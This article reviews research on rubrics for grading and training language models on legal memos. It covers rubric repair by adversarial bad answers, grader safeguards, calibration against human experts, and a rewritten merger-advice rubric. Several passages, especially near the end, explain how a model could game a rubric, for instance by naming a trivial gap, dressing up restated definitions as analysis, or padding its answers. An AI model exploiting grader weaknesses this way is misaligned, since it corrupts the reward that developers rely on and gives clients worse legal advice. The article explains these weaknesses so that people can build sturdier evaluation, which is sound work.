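The ranking was crude, which probably explains much of the gap. It placed criteria higher when they resembled many others in the pool, so it could keep five versions of one requirement and drop an important one that appeared only once. A better method would account for what each criterion adds to those already chosen. Two versions of simply asking a model to prune the list gave worse results than keeping the whole pool.

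The exact figures are uncertain because the same model wrote the criteria and decided whether they matched the lawyers', no person checked the matches, and there were only four test tasks. Useful criteria that the lawyers had overlooked also earned no credit.

Still, the results suggest that a lawyer could choose criteria from a long list, with the duplicates grouped together, instead of writing them from scratch. Nagl recommends labelling each drafted criterion to show whether it restates the task or the model solution, adds an alternative, proposes a weight, or assumes something that an expert must confirm. The assumptions probably need the closest reading. Karkehabadi and colleagues did not test whether lawyers would choose better than the ranking did, or how long it would take them.

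### Attacking a rubric before training starts

Careful selection can still leave faults that nobody has thought of. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses bad answers that earn full marks to search for these faults before training begins. The method accepts a revision of the rubric only if the bad answer scores lower than before and a reviewing model confirms that the new criteria catch the defect without damaging the others. The model's check is needed because a revision could otherwise fix one fault by deleting a useful criterion.

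The repaired rubrics picked the better answer about three percentage points more often than rubrics from the best competing method, Zhang and colleagues' refinement on strong answers. On one group of tests, repair raised the average number of criteria only from 4.4 to 4.7, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than a longer list.

Stronger models gained less from the repairs on that group of tests. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote and repaired the rubrics, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% when GLM-5.1 did. A model that writes good rubrics on the first attempt leaves fewer faults to find, or at least fewer that it can detect.

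Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 ordinary user questions. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, with GPT-4.1 judging the answers. They also seemed to encourage less padding. For one 7-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues' rubrics produced a higher win rate on one benchmark than the repaired rubrics did, 40.0% against 39.6%, but after an adjustment for length the repaired rubrics were ahead, 33.6% to 31.9%.

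The same model's average score on a difficult part of HealthBench rose from 28.9 to 32.2 after training with the repaired rubrics, and to 29.6 with the unrepaired ones. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, which were not used in the repairs or the training, so this is better evidence than a higher score on the training rubrics would be. However, the scores were not adjusted for response length.

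None of the tests involved legal work, and no expert checked whether the defects were real. The method needs several rounds of model calls, but only once per rubric. That would cost little compared with three hours of a lawyer's time, so the method seems worth trying on legal rubrics if a lawyer reviews the changes. A developer could combine it with Rubric Dropout, which acts during training rather than repairing the rubric beforehand, but Yang and colleagues did not test the combination.

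### Checks while the grader works

The grader's instructions can rule out some generous readings. Chen and colleagues told their grader to mark a criterion as unmet if the answer's wording was too general or if matching it to the criterion took several steps of inference. This should reduce undeserved credit for implied content, although they did not measure the effect.

#### Quotations and totals

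A grader can also quote the passage that earns each credit, and a program can confirm that the passage appears in the memo. This easily catches invented evidence. But the program would also accept the quotation "the supplier's consent is required" if the full sentence were "The supplier may argue that the supplier's consent is required, but it is not." Nor does it test whether a genuine statement deserves the points. A criterion about an omission has no passage to quote, so the grader has to give a reason instead. If a quotation fails the check, Nagl would repeat the grading or send the memo to an expert, so that the memo's author doesn't lose points for the grader's mistake.

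Code should also calculate the total, because language models make mistakes when adding, and a program can apply the weights, limits and rules that set a score to zero the same way every time. The program needs to accept more than two possible marks for each criterion, since "not applicable", "uncertain" and "quotation check failed" all differ from "unmet".

#### Repeated runs and calibration

Nagl suggests grading a sample several times, with two graders and with each version of the rubric, to measure how much the scores vary with the run, the grader and the rubric. This variation should be small compared with the real differences between memos. Repetition multiplies the work of grading and cannot reveal a mistake that the grader makes every time, and a bad rubric can still produce scores that are consistent but wrong.

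Comparing the grader's marks with those of human markers is therefore essential. The human markers should work independently, without seeing the model's marks, because second markers tend to move towards a mark they have already seen. The two bankers who marked BankerVerifierBench worked this way. Dücker and colleagues also drew the work equally from two AI models, so that the labels would not reflect one model's typical mistakes.

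A grader that agrees well with experts on one type of task may not do so on another. Shi and colleagues compared possible graders with three legal experts on a sample of at least 10% of the questions in each legal field. GPT-5.1's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.81 on case analysis but only 0.47 on consultations. For Gemini 3 Pro, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.86.

Nagl adds several warnings from other research:

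- Updates to a grading model have changed its severity by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, so developers should repeat the comparison after every update.
- If several marks are defensible, the comparison should accept all of them. Graders chosen for matching a single forced answer performed up to 31% worse.
- Adjusting the rubric's weights until the scores match human scores changes the standard itself. An expert should approve that decision.

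#### Rubric versions and expert referral

Graders will find faulty criteria after they start work. Nagl recommends recording each correction as a new version of the rubric and regrading all earlier work on the criteria that changed. Otherwise, two identical memos could get different scores because one was graded before a correction and the other after it.

An expert should review any memo that takes an unforeseen approach, contradicts itself, scores close to the pass mark or receives an automatic zero, however confident the model grader is. The expert should form a view before seeing the model's score and should make the final decision.

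Referring answers to human graders can take a lot of work. In one calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to grade about 70% of the items to reach human accuracy. Referral is mostly impossible in training, since a single run may involve a million answers. Experts can read a small sample and correct the rubric or the grader, but they can't correct each reward before the model learns from it.

#### Untested combinations

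Each of these safeguards has some support, but nobody has shown that they work together on legal answers. Nagl is particularly unsure whether experts would notice a wrong mark that comes with a confident explanation. Checking each sentence may also conflict with allowing alternative paths, because a grader could treat a sound argument on a path the rubric didn't anticipate as needless content. No published experiment has trained a legal model with a rubric that combines separate paths, fatal errors and penalties for padding.

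### The merger rubric, rewritten

Here is how a lawyer might rewrite the five-criterion merger rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| States that the merger triggers the clause | 2 |
| Applies the clause's wording on ownership to the terms of this merger | 4 |
| Tells the client to obtain the supplier's consent before closing | 1 |
| Explains how to request consent under this contract | 1 |
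| Says whether there is still time to give notice | 1 |
| Names a document or fact that the author could not check and that could change the answer | 1 |
| **Maximum** | **10** |
| Each false statement about the contract or the law | −1 |
| Each paragraph that does not help the client decide or act | −0.5, up to −2 |
| Tells the client that it can close without consent | Total becomes 0 |
| Relies on a clause or court decision that does not exist | Total becomes 0 |

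Code adds up the points, with a minimum score of zero. A lawyer confirms each automatic zero and reads any memo that raises an issue outside the rubric.

Memo A now gets zero because it says the merger does not trigger the clause. Even if the grader missed that error, the memo would earn only about two points, for explaining how and when to ask for consent. Memo B gets six if it explains why the merger triggers the clause and two if it only says so. Pasting in the contract or adding a stock disclaimer earns nothing.

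The new rubric still has faults. A model could meet the last positive criterion by naming a trivial gap, such as not having seen the signed original. It could also repeat the clause's definition next to the merger terms so that it looks like analysis, and a lenient grader might award all four points. The deduction for false statements depends on the grader's knowledge of the law, so a grader that makes the same mistake as the memo will deduct nothing.

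The penalty for needless paragraphs could discourage a model from raising a tax problem that the rubric's author overlooked. Referral helps only if the grader recognizes the problem as a new issue rather than padding. In training, the automatic zeros would give a careful memo with one invented case the same reward as a blank page, so a model that often invents cases would have little reason to improve the rest of its work.

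A memo could earn all ten points and still give poor advice. When the company asks for consent, the supplier learns that the company needs a favor, and the supplier may demand a higher price in return. An experienced partner would think about when to ask and what to offer. The lawyer could add a criterion for this, but the right approach depends on how badly each company needs the other, which the contract does not show.
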